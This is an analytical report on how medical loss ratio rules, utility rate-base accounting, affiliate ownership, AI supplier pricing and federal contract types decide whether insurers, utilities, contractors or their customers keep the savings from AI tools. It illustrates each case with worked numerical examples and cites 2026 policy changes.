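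Uncertainty about claims gives insurers another reason to cut them. An insurer sets its premiums before it knows what its customers' care will cost. It bears the whole loss if claims are too high but returns part of the gain if they are too low. Suppose premiums are $1,000 million, administration costs $150 million, and claims are equally likely to be $850 million or $750 million. If rebates are based on one year alone, the insurer earns nothing when claims are high and $50 million, after a $50 million rebate, when they are low. A tool that cuts claims by $10 million adds $10 million to its profit when claims are high and nothing when they are low, so on average the insurer keeps $5 million, half of the saving. Basing rebates on three years of results lets good years offset bad ones, which usually reduces rebates and lets the insurer keep more.

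Claims now seem quite likely to exceed what insurers planned for. The accounting and consulting firm PwC expects medical costs to rise by 9% in the employer market and 8.5% in the individual market in 2027, partly because doctors and hospitals are using AI to document and bill for more of their work, Axios reports. If an insurer plans for $800 million in claims and they come in 2% higher, it loses $16 million, or about a third of its profit, and it cannot raise that year's premiums to make up the loss.

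## Which AI spending counts as an allowed cost

When an insurer pays for AI to reduce claims, federal rules determine whether the payment counts as care or overhead. Utility regulators similarly decide whether a utility's AI spending counts as an investment or an expense. These categories can change who pays for the same software and who profits from it.

### Owned software and subscriptions

A utility that buys a program and runs it on its own computers can add the cost to its rate base and earn a return, as it does on a substation. If it rents the program over the internet, the fee is usually an operating cost, which earns no return.

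Suppose a utility can buy a system for planning maintenance for $25 million, or subscribe to an equally good one for $4 million a year. Either will last five years. Shareholders supply half the money for an investment at a 10% return, and lenders supply the rest at 4%. Leaving out tax, the choices compare as follows:

| $ million over five years | Software | Interest to lenders | Return to shareholders | Customers pay |
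|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned system | 25 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 30.3 |
| Subscription, paid yearly | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Subscription, paid in advance and added to the rate base | 20 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 24.2 |

Customers pay about $10 million more for the owned system. If the cost of equity is 8%, shareholders gain about $750,000, far less than the $26 million a utility can keep from a tool that saves $10 million a year. The accounting category is therefore unlikely to stop a utility from using AI to cut labor costs, but it may affect which version the utility buys.

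The category matters more for big, long-lived systems, such as those that handle customers' accounts and bills. An executive at the software company Oracle told Greentech Media that replacing such a system can cost a large utility hundreds of millions of dollars (St. John, 2020). On a $300 million system that lasts 15 years, shareholders would collect $120 million, which is $24 million more than they need at an 8% cost of equity.

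A consultant told Utility Dive in 2016 that a subscription supplier would have to halve its usual charge to make up for the profit a utility would earn by owning the system instead. That seems plausible for the 15-year system, where the shareholders' return is 40% of the purchase price, but less so for the five-year system, where it is only 15%.

In 2016, NARUC, the association of state regulators, encouraged state commissions to consider improving their treatment of cloud computing, meaning software and computing power rented over the internet (*2016 Annual Meeting Resolutions*). The resolution does not bind any state, but it suggested that utilities could earn a return on both rented and owned software, according to Utility Dive.

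### What states and accounting rules allow

New York's regulator had already said in May 2016 that a utility could prepay a software lease and earn a return on the unused part. The third row of the table shows how this works. Prepaying removes most of the utility's reason to prefer the owned system, but the cheaper option still earns shareholders less. A trade group's article in Utility Dive lists the lower earnings among the method's drawbacks, along with the difficulty of prepaying for more than a few years.

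Utilities also cannot easily prepay for AI when the supplier charges by use, because the bill depends on how much their staff will use the tool. Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported in July 2026 that AI companies had moved business customers from subscriptions to a small fee for each query.

Other states have decided case by case. According to St. John, in 2019 Alabama's regulator took less than a month to let Alabama Power earn a return on software investments that included cloud services. Pennsylvania let two utilities treat only the cost of setting up cloud systems as an asset.

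Illinois came closest to adopting a general rule. The proposal would have let utilities treat 80% of their cloud spending as investment, but the state's commission rejected it in 2020 by three votes to two. The majority objected that it lacked consumer protections and gave the commission little oversight. The two dissenters replied that the 80% share came from methods the state already used for software that utilities own.

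National accounting rules have moved partway toward treating cloud services as assets, as *The Power of Accounting* (Brockbank, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes. Since 2018, US accounting standards have let companies record the cost of setting up a cloud service as an asset, even when the service fee is an expense. In December 2019 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose system of accounts most state commissions follow, adopted the same treatment for utilities. If an AI service costs $2 million to set up and $4 million a year to use, a utility can record only the $2 million as an asset under these rules.

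More recent changes have not altered this. FERC's *Accounting and Reporting Treatment of Certain Renewable Energy Assets* (2023) created separate accounts for computer hardware and software from January 2025. PwC's *Financial reporting to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026) says this mostly moves existing items into new accounts. The change should still help a state commission see how much a utility spends on each kind of software. PwC also describes a 2025 accounting standard that lets companies start recording the cost of internal software as an asset once managers have committed the money and expect to finish the project. That helps a utility that builds its own AI system more than one that pays a supplier by the query.

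Some evidence suggests that utilities respond to these rules. In a survey of 152 US utilities that Brockbank and colleagues cite, 58% said they had chosen owned software over cloud services because they could not earn a return on the cloud. Brockbank and colleagues also studied 174 rate cases at 71 utilities and found that mentions of cloud computing rose sharply from 2018. They compared 41 utilities that seemed to have approval to earn a return on cloud spending with 15 that had not asked for it. Spending that the 41 utilities recorded as cloud assets rose from about $3 million in 2017 to $82 million in 2022. Their average power outage became 46 to 55 minutes shorter relative to the other group.

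The study probably overstates the effect of the accounting change. Its evidence of approval is mainly the words "cloud computing" or "software as a service" in a rate case. Its spending data include only what utilities list as a special kind of asset, so some of the increase may be money they were already spending under another label. Nearly $2 million a year per utility also seems too little to shorten outages by that much. Utilities were moving to the cloud anyway. In Oracle's surveys, the share using cloud software rose from 45% in 2016 to 71% in 2019, and most of that rise came before FERC acted.

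### AI that counts as medical spending

A health insurer can gain by having AI spending classified as quality improvement, because the medical loss ratio counts quality improvement together with claims. Suppose an insurer at its 80% minimum spends $4 million a year on an AI tool. If the tool counts as overhead, the $4 million comes out of profit. If it counts as quality improvement, the insurer may charge up to $5 million more in premiums, which would cover the tool and add $1 million to profit. The classification can therefore raise annual profit by $5 million. An insurer well above its minimum does not have this incentive.

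eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality* sets the federal test. The activity must aim to improve health in ways that the insurer can measure, and must rest on medical evidence or accepted clinical practice. Its main purpose must be something like better outcomes, fewer hospital readmissions or safer care. Information technology that supports such an activity counts too. eCFR's *Expenditures related to Health Information Technology and meaningful use requirements* gives examples, including patient portals and systems that track whether a treatment leads to better results. Neither rule mentions AI, so the category depends on what the insurer uses it for.

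| Use of AI | Does the cost count toward the 80% or 85%? |
|---|---|
| Finding patients likely to return to the hospital and arranging follow-up care | Yes |
| Checking prescriptions in advance for dangerous drug interactions | Yes |
| Coaching people with a chronic disease by proven methods | Yes |
| Deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance | Only the part that improves health quality |
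| Answering calls to a medical hotline | Only the part that improves health quality |
| Reviewing treatment that is under way or finished | No |
| Processing claims or detecting fraud | No |
| Negotiating with hospitals, checking doctors' credentials or marketing | No |

The rule also excludes anything designed primarily to control costs, which makes advance approval hard to classify. The same model might reject one scan because it is unsafe for the patient and another because a cheaper test would do. The insurer has to divide the model's cost between these two purposes, and it knows far more about them than an auditor does. It must also leave out the share of the cost attributable to self-funded plans. If two-thirds of the people a tool helps are in such plans, at most a third of its cost can count.

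In *Gaming the Medical Loss Ratio*, written for the think tank FREOPP, Rigney accuses insurers of stretching the quality improvement category to cover computer upgrades, marketing and fraud prevention, and wants the government to publish a list of spending that can never qualify, including software upgrades, general outreach and claims systems. The federal rule already excludes claims systems, marketing and fraud prevention, so if insurers are counting those, the problem is enforcement. A ban on software upgrades would be new, but it could disqualify a program that keeps patients out of the hospital.

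Rigney does not estimate how much spending insurers mislabel, and the category was too small for much abuse in the years Cicala and colleagues studied. AI could tempt insurers to mislabel more, because one system can both do office work and support care.

The category also affects which claims savings an insurer at its minimum will pursue. Suppose a fraud detector and a program that prevents readmissions each cost $4 million a year and cut claims by $10 million. If premiums fall with the limit, both purchases reduce the insurer's profit, the fraud detector by $6.5 million and the readmission program by $1.5 million. Customers save $12.5 million in premiums with the fraud detector and $7.5 million with the readmission program, plus any benefit to their health. The rule therefore makes the fraud detector much harder for the insurer to justify.

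### Payments to an insurer's own clinics and pharmacies

Several large insurers belong to groups that also own clinics, pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug prices and handle drug claims. A payment from the insurer to one of these affiliates counts as medical spending, but the limit does not apply to the affiliate's profit.

The Center for American Progress' *Medical Loss Ratio Reform Can Help Curb Corporate Power* gives the example of a heart test for which an insurer pays an independent practice $100. If the insurer's parent company buys the practice, it can have the practice charge $200. The insurer then reports spending $200 on care, and the extra $100 stays within the parent company.

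The group can keep an AI saving in the same way. For example, the insurer at its 80% minimum might use AI in its own clinics to cut their costs by $10 million.

| $ million | Claims the insurer reports | Highest premiums | Insurer's profit | Clinics' extra profit | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Clinics save 10 and keep their prices | 800 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | +10 |
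| Clinics save 10 and pass it on to the insurer | 790 | 987.5 | 47.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Clinics save nothing and raise prices by 10 | 810 | 1,012.5 | 52.5 | 10 | +12.5 |

The group keeps the whole saving if the clinics keep their prices the same, and loses money if they pass the saving on. So an insurer at its minimum has a good reason to install AI in a clinic that its parent owns, even though it would gain nothing if the same AI made an outside clinic cheaper. The last row shows that the group would gain even more by raising the clinics' prices, if customers accepted the higher premiums. Rigney expects competition to prevent this in markets with many insurers, but not where one insurer dominates.

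Affiliates also make it harder to tell from an insurer's published ratio whether the limit binds. An insurer that reports spending 90% of premiums on care may be well above its minimum because care is expensive, or because some of its profit has moved to a clinic or pharmacy in the same group.

### How much insurers pay their affiliates

Internal sales at the largest group are growing. According to the Center for American Progress, UnitedHealth Group expected nearly $165 billion of sales between its own companies in 2025, about 27% of its total business, up from 15% in 2008. Rigney puts internal sales in the first nine months of 2023 at nearly 36% of revenue. That figure is higher because Rigney divides by sales to outsiders alone. With internal sales included in the total, the 2023 share is also about 27%.

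Price comparisons are better evidence that internal prices are too high than large internal sales are. A group that buys clinics will have more internal sales at any price, so large sales alone do not show that the prices are too high. The Center for American Progress reports that MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, found in 2023 that insurers consistently paid more for drugs at pharmacies they owned than at independent ones. A 2024 investigation by the news site STAT found that UnitedHealth pays doctors in its own groups more than other doctors.

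The most striking examples involve single drugs. Two senators cited a 2023 Wall Street Journal analysis of what insurers' affiliated pharmacies charged for generic drugs. The prices were 27.4 times a reference price at CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, 24.2 times at Cigna and 3.5 times at UnitedHealth. The rule permits such markups, but these examples don't measure how much insurers overpay on average. Insurers might also pay an affiliated clinic more because its patients are sicker or because its contract makes it responsible for the cost of their later treatment.

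The Center for American Progress acknowledges that nobody outside the companies has comprehensive data on these prices. Rigney expects the objection that the criticism is speculative, and replies that insurers could settle the matter by showing how they spend the money.

### Ways to close the affiliate gap

The progressive Center for American Progress and Rigney, who prefers competition to margin rules, propose similar remedies. Insurers would have to disclose what they pay their affiliates, and any amount above a benchmark would not count toward the medical loss ratio. If a Medicare insurer paid its own doctor $250 for a service that Medicare prices at $100, only $100 would count. For other insurance, the benchmark could be a multiple of Medicare's price or the regional average that insurers pay.

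A benchmark of this kind would limit markups but would not pass AI savings on to customers. If the clinics cut their costs by $10 million and still charge the benchmark price, the group keeps the $10 million. Customers gain only when the benchmark falls, perhaps because independent clinics adopt the same tools and accept lower prices. A stricter rule could count only the affiliate's actual cost. That would pass savings to customers at once but remove the group's reason to look for them.

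The Center for American Progress also discusses banning insurers from owning clinics or pharmacies. Arkansas has passed a law barring pharmacy benefit managers from owning pharmacies, and companies have challenged it in court. With separate owners, a clinic that saved money with AI would keep the savings until insurers bargained for lower prices, and an insurer at its minimum has little reason to bargain hard. Federal health officials have asked for comments on affiliates several times since 2022 but had made no significant changes when the Center wrote.

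### What an AI supplier can charge

Suppliers can also take much of the saving, whether or not the buyer has a profit cap. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a small economy that buys AI from one foreign supplier. The supplier charges each firm an access fee, plus a usage fee for each unit the firm produces. A firm that adopts the AI no longer needs its less skilled workers. It adopts only if doing so is at least as profitable as keeping those workers while its rivals use AI.

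This condition puts a ceiling on the usage fee:

highest usage fee = m × [F / (F + A)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − k

Here m is the cost of a unit without AI, k is the cost of the skilled labor that the firm still needs with AI, A is the access fee, F is the firm's other fixed cost, and σ measures how strongly customers react to price. Suppose a unit costs $100 without AI, with $60 going to skilled labor and $40 to work that the AI would replace. With no access fee, the supplier can charge a usage fee of up to $40, the whole saving. If the access fee is 10% of F and σ is 5, the maximum usage fee falls to $37.60.

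Widespread AI adoption lowers the ceiling on the supplier's price by making the old method cheaper. If the displaced workers' wages fall by 10%, a firm can have the work done the old way for $36, so the supplier can charge no more than that, even without an access fee.

Athey and Scott Morton find that the AI supplier typically charges as much as firms will pay. It may charge less if its fees would reduce the country's income enough to hurt its own sales. If a regulator limits only one of its two fees, the supplier raises the other. The firms in the model have no profit caps and would rather pay less, but they have no other supplier.

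A buyer whose profits are capped may not want a lower fee for an AI tool. For example, a tool might save $10 million a year before its supplier's fee of $9 million.

| $ million a year | Supplier's fee | Buyer's profit | Customers' gain | Change in buyer's profit if the fee were $5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, before prices reset | 9 | +1 | 0 | +4 |
| Utility, after prices reset | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
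| Company that charges cost plus 10% | 9 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Insurer at 80%, tool for office work | 9 | +1 | 0 | +4 |
| Insurer at 80%, tool that cuts claims and counts as quality improvement | 9 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −1 |

The company that charges cost plus 10% again earns more when the fee is higher, even if the fee exceeds what the tool saves. At a fee of $12 million, its costs would be $102 million and its profit $10.2 million, more than it earned without the tool. The insurer that buys a quality improvement tool has the same incentive, but the insurer that automates its office work should bargain as hard as any unregulated firm.

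A utility's incentive to bargain over the subscription fee depends on when it signs the contract. If it agrees to the fee during the test year, the regulator builds the fee into prices, and customers pay it. If it negotiates just after prices reset, a cut from $9 million to $5 million is worth $10.3 million to the utility over the next three years. Letting the utility earn a return on the subscription weakens this incentive, because a higher fee increases the investment that earns the return. If the utility prepays three years of the service, shareholders collect $2.7 million in returns at the $9 million fee and $1.5 million at the $5 million fee.

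### What limits the supplier's share

Competition among suppliers is the most obvious limit on AI prices, but it helps only if the buyer is willing to switch. Firms that pay their own AI bills react to prices. Dayen reports that Uber, Tesla, Meta and Microsoft capped workers' AI use after suppliers began charging by use. A utility has the same reason to limit use between price reviews, but much less reason in a test year.

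A regulator's power to reject imprudent spending may not protect customers much. If a supplier charges a utility $9 million for a $10 million saving, the purchase would pass a simple test of whether the benefit exceeds the cost, even though the supplier takes 90% of the saving. The regulator would also have to ask whether the utility could have bought the same saving for less, for example by requiring competing bids. Health insurers face no equivalent review of each purchase under the medical loss ratio, which only adds up their spending by category.

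Athey and Scott Morton suggest that open models, which anyone can download and run, might hold down the prices that leading suppliers charge. Suppose an open model would save a utility $8 million a year and cost $3 million to run, a net saving of $5 million. A buyer that kept its savings would then pay at most $5 million for a leading supplier's tool that saves $10 million. A buyer that passes the fee on to customers might never make this comparison, but a regulator could, and could then allow only $5 million of the fee in prices.

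Capital bias might even help open models, because a utility can add the computers that run them to its rate base. This could lead the utility to choose the open model when the supplier's model is the better value, for example if the supplier cut its fee to $4 million.

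## Government contracts that repay costs

A federal agency picks a profit rule each time it signs a contract, while a utility or a health insurer works under the same rule for years. A contractor's $10 million saving from AI can therefore go entirely to the government on one contract and entirely to the contractor on the next, even when the same people do the same work on both.

### The main types of contract

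A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a set fee in dollars. The current federal purchasing rules, *FAR Overhaul*, describe two forms. In the first, the contractor normally has to deliver a finished product, such as a research report, to collect the whole fee. In the second, it has to supply a set amount of effort over a set period. An AI tool that saves hours lowers the agency's bill under the first form, but under the second the contractor still owes the hours, so the agency gets more work instead of a smaller bill.

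A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract splits any difference between the target cost and the actual cost:

fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

With an 80/20 split, the contractor keeps 20% of any saving. The contract also sets a minimum and a maximum fee, so savings beyond a certain point may not add to the contractor's profit.

The price in a fixed-price contract does not depend on what the contractor spends, so a contractor that starts using an AI tool after signing keeps the saving. However, before an agency agrees to a large price without competition, the law may require the contractor to certify that its cost data are accurate, complete and current. If the data are defective, the agency can reclaim money. This duty covers facts, such as trial results, rather than predictions, so a contractor subject to it must disclose any savings from an AI tool that it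 has already measured.

Finally, under a labor-hour contract the agency pays a fixed rate for each hour worked, which covers wages, overhead and profit.

### Limits on the fee

Congress bans fees that grow with actual cost and also limits the size of a fixed fee. For military purchasing, the U.S. Code's *Contracts awarded using procedures other than sealed-bid procedures* sets the limit at 15% of the estimated cost for research and development and 10% for most other work. The U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* sets the same limits for civilian agencies. The agency head estimates the cost when the two sides sign, so a later saving does not lower the limit.

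Military contracts for the design of public projects have a different limit, under which the designer's costs and fee together may not exceed 6% of the project's estimated cost. If a bridge is estimated to cost $100 million, a designer that spends $5.5 million can collect a fee of at most $500,000. If AI cuts its design costs to $4.5 million, the maximum fee on the next such bridge rises to $1.5 million, though the agency need not agree to pay that much.

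The government and its contractors negotiate most fees, starting from the Pentagon's guidelines. *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?* (Arnold, McNicol and Fasana, 2009), a study for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, gives an example for a risky development project. The government's negotiator allows 7% for technical risk and 6% for the difficulty of managing the work, and averages them to 6.5%. The negotiator then adds half a point for the small cost risk that the contractor bears and a full point for its record of controlling costs, which brings the fee to 8%.

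### The $10 million tool under each contract

Suppose a one-year contract has an estimated cost of $100 million and a fee of $8 million. The contractor then uses AI to do the work for $90 million, including the cost of the tool.

| $ million | Government pays | Contractor's cost | Contractor's profit | Government's gain | Contractor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 108 | 100 | 8 | – | – |
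| Cost plus fixed fee | 98 | 90 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Cost plus incentive fee, 80/20 split | 100 | 90 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Fixed price | 108 | 90 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Labor-hour | 97.2 | 90 | 7.2 | 10.8 | −0.8 |
| Follow-on contract at the new cost plus 8% | 97.2 | 90 | 7.2 | 10.8 | −0.8 |

The labor-hour row assumes that the agency pays $150 an hour and that the tool cuts the 720,000 hours by a tenth. The contractor loses profit on every hour it saves, as it would under the percentage fee that Congress banned. Its loss could be much larger in practice. If a quarter of its costs are rent and other overhead that don't shrink with the hours, its costs drop by only $7.5 million and its profit falls to $4.7 million. A contractor whose staff can move straight to other paying work avoids most of this loss.

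The hourly rate does reward AI that lowers the cost of each hour. If a tool lets a less experienced employee do a job that used to need an expensive specialist, the contractor's cost per hour falls while the rate stays the same, provided the employee meets the qualifications in the contract. A labor-hour contractor therefore has a reason to look for such tools and to avoid AI that reduces the number of hours needed.

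Some fixed-price contracts also pay for effort. *FAR Overhaul* permits them only if the agency is reasonably sure that less effort would not achieve the same result. AI makes that harder to claim for a study that mostly involves reading and summarizing documents.

### How the next contract changes the gain

In the last row of the table, the fee falls to $7.2 million because the negotiators apply the same 8% to a lower cost. The ban on percentage fees covers only a single contract, so negotiators can still use a percentage to set the fee at renewal. Under the fixed-fee contract, the contractor gains nothing from the tool in the first year and then earns $800,000 a year less for as long as the work continues.

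The 80/20 contract may not reward using the tool either. The contractor gains $2 million in the first year but loses $2.4 million in fees over three years of follow-on contracts. Under a one-year fixed-price contract, it gains $10 million at the start, and lower fees would take more than twelve years to cancel that out. The contractor may also worry about the ratchet effect, in which the agency takes one saving as a sign that it can demand another.

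A good record of cutting costs can make up the difference. The guidelines that Arnold and colleagues describe allow up to four percentage points of fee for cost efficiency. One more point on the follow-on contract would raise the fee to 9% of $90 million, or $8.1 million. But the contractor has to trust that a future official will notice the saving and reward it. Arnold and colleagues also found no basis for estimating how much more effort contractors make in return for the extra points.

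Competition gives the contractor another reason to use the tool. If it has a 50% chance of keeping the work at the old cost, its expected fee is $4 million. At the new cost, it needs a 56% chance to expect the same fee. Cutting the cost by a tenth could well raise its chances by more than those six percentage points, but only if rivals can bid. In military contracting, the company that developed a weapon is often the only one able to build it.

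Contractors also have weak incentives to cut overhead, such as accounting or legal work, which they spread over all their contracts. Suppose 60% of a contractor's work is cost-plus and 40% is fixed-price. If AI cuts its overhead by $10 million, the government gets $6 million immediately, and the contractor keeps $4 million until its fixed prices reset. In *Choice of Contract Type and Other Policy Initiatives for Reducing Contract Prices*, another IDA study, Harmon and Arnold (2013) conclude that such contractors invest too little in cutting overhead. The government also repays 60% of the price of the AI tool, so a simple subscription may still be worthwhile to the contractor. Reorganizing a whole department around AI is less attractive because the contractor bears the disruption itself.

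An AI tool that cuts costs earns a contractor more on fixed-price contracts than on contracts that repay costs, so a contractor with both kinds has a reason to use it on the fixed-price work first.

The Pentagon's guidelines also favor AI equipment over AI subscriptions. They add a separate payment of 10% to 25% of the value of the equipment a contractor uses on the job. At the middle rate of 17.5%, $10 million of computers would add $1.75 million to the first year's fee, while a $10 million subscription would add $800,000 at an 8% fee. From 1976 to 1986, the Pentagon raised the middle rate three times, eventually to 30%, and Arnold and colleagues report that contractors used more equipment per worker after each increase. Rising military orders may have contributed, and the pattern is much less clear after 1987.

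### Savings that need the government's consent

Some contracts specify how to do the work as well as what to deliver. If a contract requires two engineers to check every drawing, the contractor can't replace one of them with software without the agency's approval. It can submit a value-engineering proposal, which asks the agency to change the requirement and share the savings.

Under the traditional terms of the FAR clause, a contractor that volunteers such a change receives half of the net saving on a fixed-price contract and a quarter on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. If replacing the second engineer saves $10 million, the contractor receives $5 million or $2.5 million, before deductions for the cost of making the change. It can also receive a share of the savings on later contracts for the same item, traditionally for three to five years. Those later payments could exceed the $800,000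 a year the contractor loses when its fee falls.

However, value engineering applies only when the contract itself has to change. A contractor can use AI to schedule staff or write internal reports without changing the contract, so it cannot claim a share of those savings. This hardly matters on a fixed-price contract, where the contractor keeps the whole saving anyway. On a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, it gets nothing for the kind of office saving that AI is most likely to produce.

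### Evidence on contract type and cost

Incentives ought to reduce costs, and Arnold and colleagues find that contracts with incentive or award fees generally overrun their estimates by less than other contracts. But they warn against concluding that more incentive contracts would save money. Agencies tend to use these contracts for safer projects, which would probably overrun less anyway, and contractors can protect themselves by negotiating a higher target cost.

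For example, a contractor that expects to spend $100 million might negotiate a target of $105 million with an 80/20 split and a fee of $8 million. If it then spends $100 million, it appears to have saved about 5% and collects $9 million. The agency pays $109 million, which is $1 million more than it would have paid with a plain fixed fee. If a contractor has quietly tested an AI tool and expects to spend $90 million, and the agency accepts a target of $100 million, the contractor earns an extra $2 million for a saving it would have made anyway.

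More recent work also treats contract type as having little effect on its own. *Buying Flexibility* (Barlow, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, cites a 2008 IDA study that found no statistically significant link between contract type and cost growth. It also cites a 2016 Pentagon study in which incentive contracts did better on cost and schedule than contracts with either a fixed fee or a fixed price. The Pentagon increased fixed-price incentive contracts from 17% of its spending on major weapons in 2010 to 49% in 2019, but according to congressional auditors, it never systematically checked whether this helped.

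Most of these studies measure cost growth, the change from the original estimate. That is a poor guide to who gains from AI. If both sides lower the estimate by the $10 million they expect a tool to save, and the tool saves that much, cost growth is zero even though the work costs less.

Harmon and Arnold look more directly at the incentive to find savings. They simulate a contractor that can choose from a list of cost-cutting projects while it produces the same weapon year after year. A fixed price gives the contractor the strongest reason to invest, because it keeps more of each saving than it would under a sharing formula. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and Harmon and Arnold do not test it against actual contracts.

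Harmon and Arnold recommend the opposite for services, which include most office uses of AI. Service contractors negotiate lower fees than makers of goods, yet large service companies earn similar margins. Harmon and Arnold suspect these companies know more about their true costs than the agencies do, especially under fixed prices, so they suggest using more contracts that share savings. In 2013 they thought services might be less open to cost-cutting innovation because services rely heavily on labor. AI that writes code and drafts documents has weakened that assumption, which makes the contractor's private knowledge of its costs more valuable.

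### Work that is too uncertain for a fixed price

Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps any savings but also pays for any overruns. Boeing has lost about $7 billion on the KC-46, a refueling aircraft it agreed to develop at a fixed price, according to *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. The company has said it will no longer bid on fixed-price development contracts. L3Harris, another military contractor, has refused fixed prices on development work whose specifications are not settled.

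Besser (2025), in *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a thesis from the same school, argues that cost-plus contracts should remain the main type for major weapons, especially in early development. Mergers have left only a handful of companies able to lead these projects, so the government may have few alternatives if one walks away. A contractor will also want a higher price to accept the risk of overruns under a fixed-price contract. If a project is equally likely to cost $80 million or $120 million, the agency pays $108 million on average under a cost-plus contract with an $8 million fee. A contractor that wanted another $10 million for bearing the risk would charge a fixed price of $118 million.

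Both theses propose keeping cost-plus contracts but changing the incentive. In Miller and Clift's version, the target profit and the contractor's share of savings both depend on the target cost, so that an honest estimate earns the contractor the most profit. They support this design with economic theory and simulation, and list a trial on real projects as future work.

AI can make even familiar work hard to price for a while. Barlow proposes eight tests for a project to pass before an agency converts it from cost-plus to a fixed price, including stable requirements and a reliable record of costs. One test for production work is that recent costs stay within about 3% of plan over three months. A project whose costs have just fallen by 10% because of AI would fail that test until its costs settled. Waiting would suit the government, because it receives the savings on a cost-plus contract as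 they arrive and could then base the fixed price on the lower cost.

### The move toward fixed prices

US policy now pushes agencies to switch to fixed prices sooner. *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, President Trump's executive order of April 30, 2026, published in the Federal Register, made fixed prices the default for federal purchasing. According to the order, agencies committed about $120 billion to cost-plus consulting contracts alone in 2024.

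*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) sets out how agencies should apply the order from July 15. The agency head or a senior delegate must approve a written justification for large contracts without a fixed price. The requirement starts at $10 million for most agencies, but the threshold is higher at Homeland Security ($25 million), NASA ($35 million) and the Pentagon ($100 million). Labor-hour contracts and fixed-price contracts that pay for effort also need approval. Research and early weapons development are exempt, so much of the work that Besser wants to keep on cost-plus terms can stay on them.

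The new rules could discourage contracts that share savings. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts that agencies will use more fixed-price contracts with bonuses for quality or speed, since these are exempt from the approval requirement when the bonus is not based on cost. A bonus for finishing early could still encourage a contractor to use AI, but the agency would not share in the savings.

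Another policy favors commercial products, which are goods and services that companies also sell to the public. GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026) describes a White House budget office memo that increases scrutiny of agencies that order custom work instead. Because *FAR Overhaul* bars cost-plus contracts for commercial purchases, this policy also moves spending toward fixed prices.

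If AI cut the cost of that $120 billion of consulting work by a tenth, the government would save about $12 billion a year under cost-plus contracts. Under fixed prices based on the old costs, contractors would keep that $12 billion a year until the next negotiation. Fixed prices could still be a reasonable deal for the government, because contractors who are repaid their costs plus a fixed fee may never look for the savings. With a three-year fixed price, the government would still receive about 79% of the value of a permanent saving, as a utility's customers do when prices reset every three years.

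### When an agency can ask for a lower price

On a cost-plus contract, the agency's bill falls automatically when AI cuts the contractor's costs. On a labor-hour contract, the agency should ask for fewer hours as well as a lower rate. If AI lets consultants finish a $108 million project in 30% fewer hours, the agency could save $32.4 million at the existing rate, compared with $10.8 million from a 10% discount on the original hours. On a fixed-price contract, the agency usually has to wait until renewal to share in the savings.

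The April order also gave each agency 90 days to seek better terms on its ten largest contracts that lack fixed prices, apart from research and other exempt work. The order does not mention AI, but an agency converting a contract to a fixed price has good reason to ask how much the contractor expects to save by using AI.

If the two sides base a three-year price on the old costs, the agency pays $108 million a year and the contractor can keep $30 million of AI savings over the three years. If they assume the AI tool will work, the price is $97.2 million a year. The contractor then loses $2.8 million a year if the tool saves nothing, so it will probably resist this price unless it has already tested the tool.

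An agency can best check what the work costs when it converts a cost-plus contract to a fixed price, because the contractor has had to submit detailed reports of its spending. Barlow lists the end of those reports as a benefit of a fixed price, since both sides spend less time on paperwork. Without them, however, the agency may no longer know at the next renewal what the work costs.

### What AI suppliers have to disclose

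Congress has also reduced the cost information that agencies receive. The threshold for certified cost data rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). The defense policy act for 2026 also exempts "nontraditional" military contractors from certifying their cost data and from the rules on which costs the government will repay, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. This group includes all small businesses and, broadly, companies that have not recently held large military contracts under the full federal accounting standards. The act raised the threshold for those standards to $100 million, which should let more companies qualify as nontraditional.

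Toh and Gledhill (2025) objected to these changes in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, while Congress was still debating them. They argue that an agency cannot easily judge the price of advanced AI from the market, because the technology is new and a few companies dominate it. The military also buys a growing number of AI products without competition. Products adapted for military use can count as commercial if they resemble something sold to the public, and sellers of commercial products do not have to supply certified data, whatever the price. Toh and Gledhill's examples are Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyze satellite and drone images, and underwater drones from the weapons maker Anduril.

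The exemption can hide a supplier's savings. Suppose the Army pays $50 million a year for an AI system that costs its supplier $20 million a year to run, and cheaper computing then cuts the running cost to $10 million. The Army's negotiator would see the change at the next renewal if the supplier had to provide certified data, but under the exemption the negotiator sees only that the Army paid $50 million last time.

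Toh and Gledhill's evidence of overcharging comes from older industries. The Pentagon's inspector general found that TransDigm, which sells aircraft parts, made $20.8 million in excess profits on contracts from 2017 to 2019, helped by a high disclosure threshold. Honeywell doubled the price of a helicopter engine after it was classed as commercial. These cases show that suppliers can overcharge a buyer who has one supplier and little cost information, but they do not show that AI companies are doing so.

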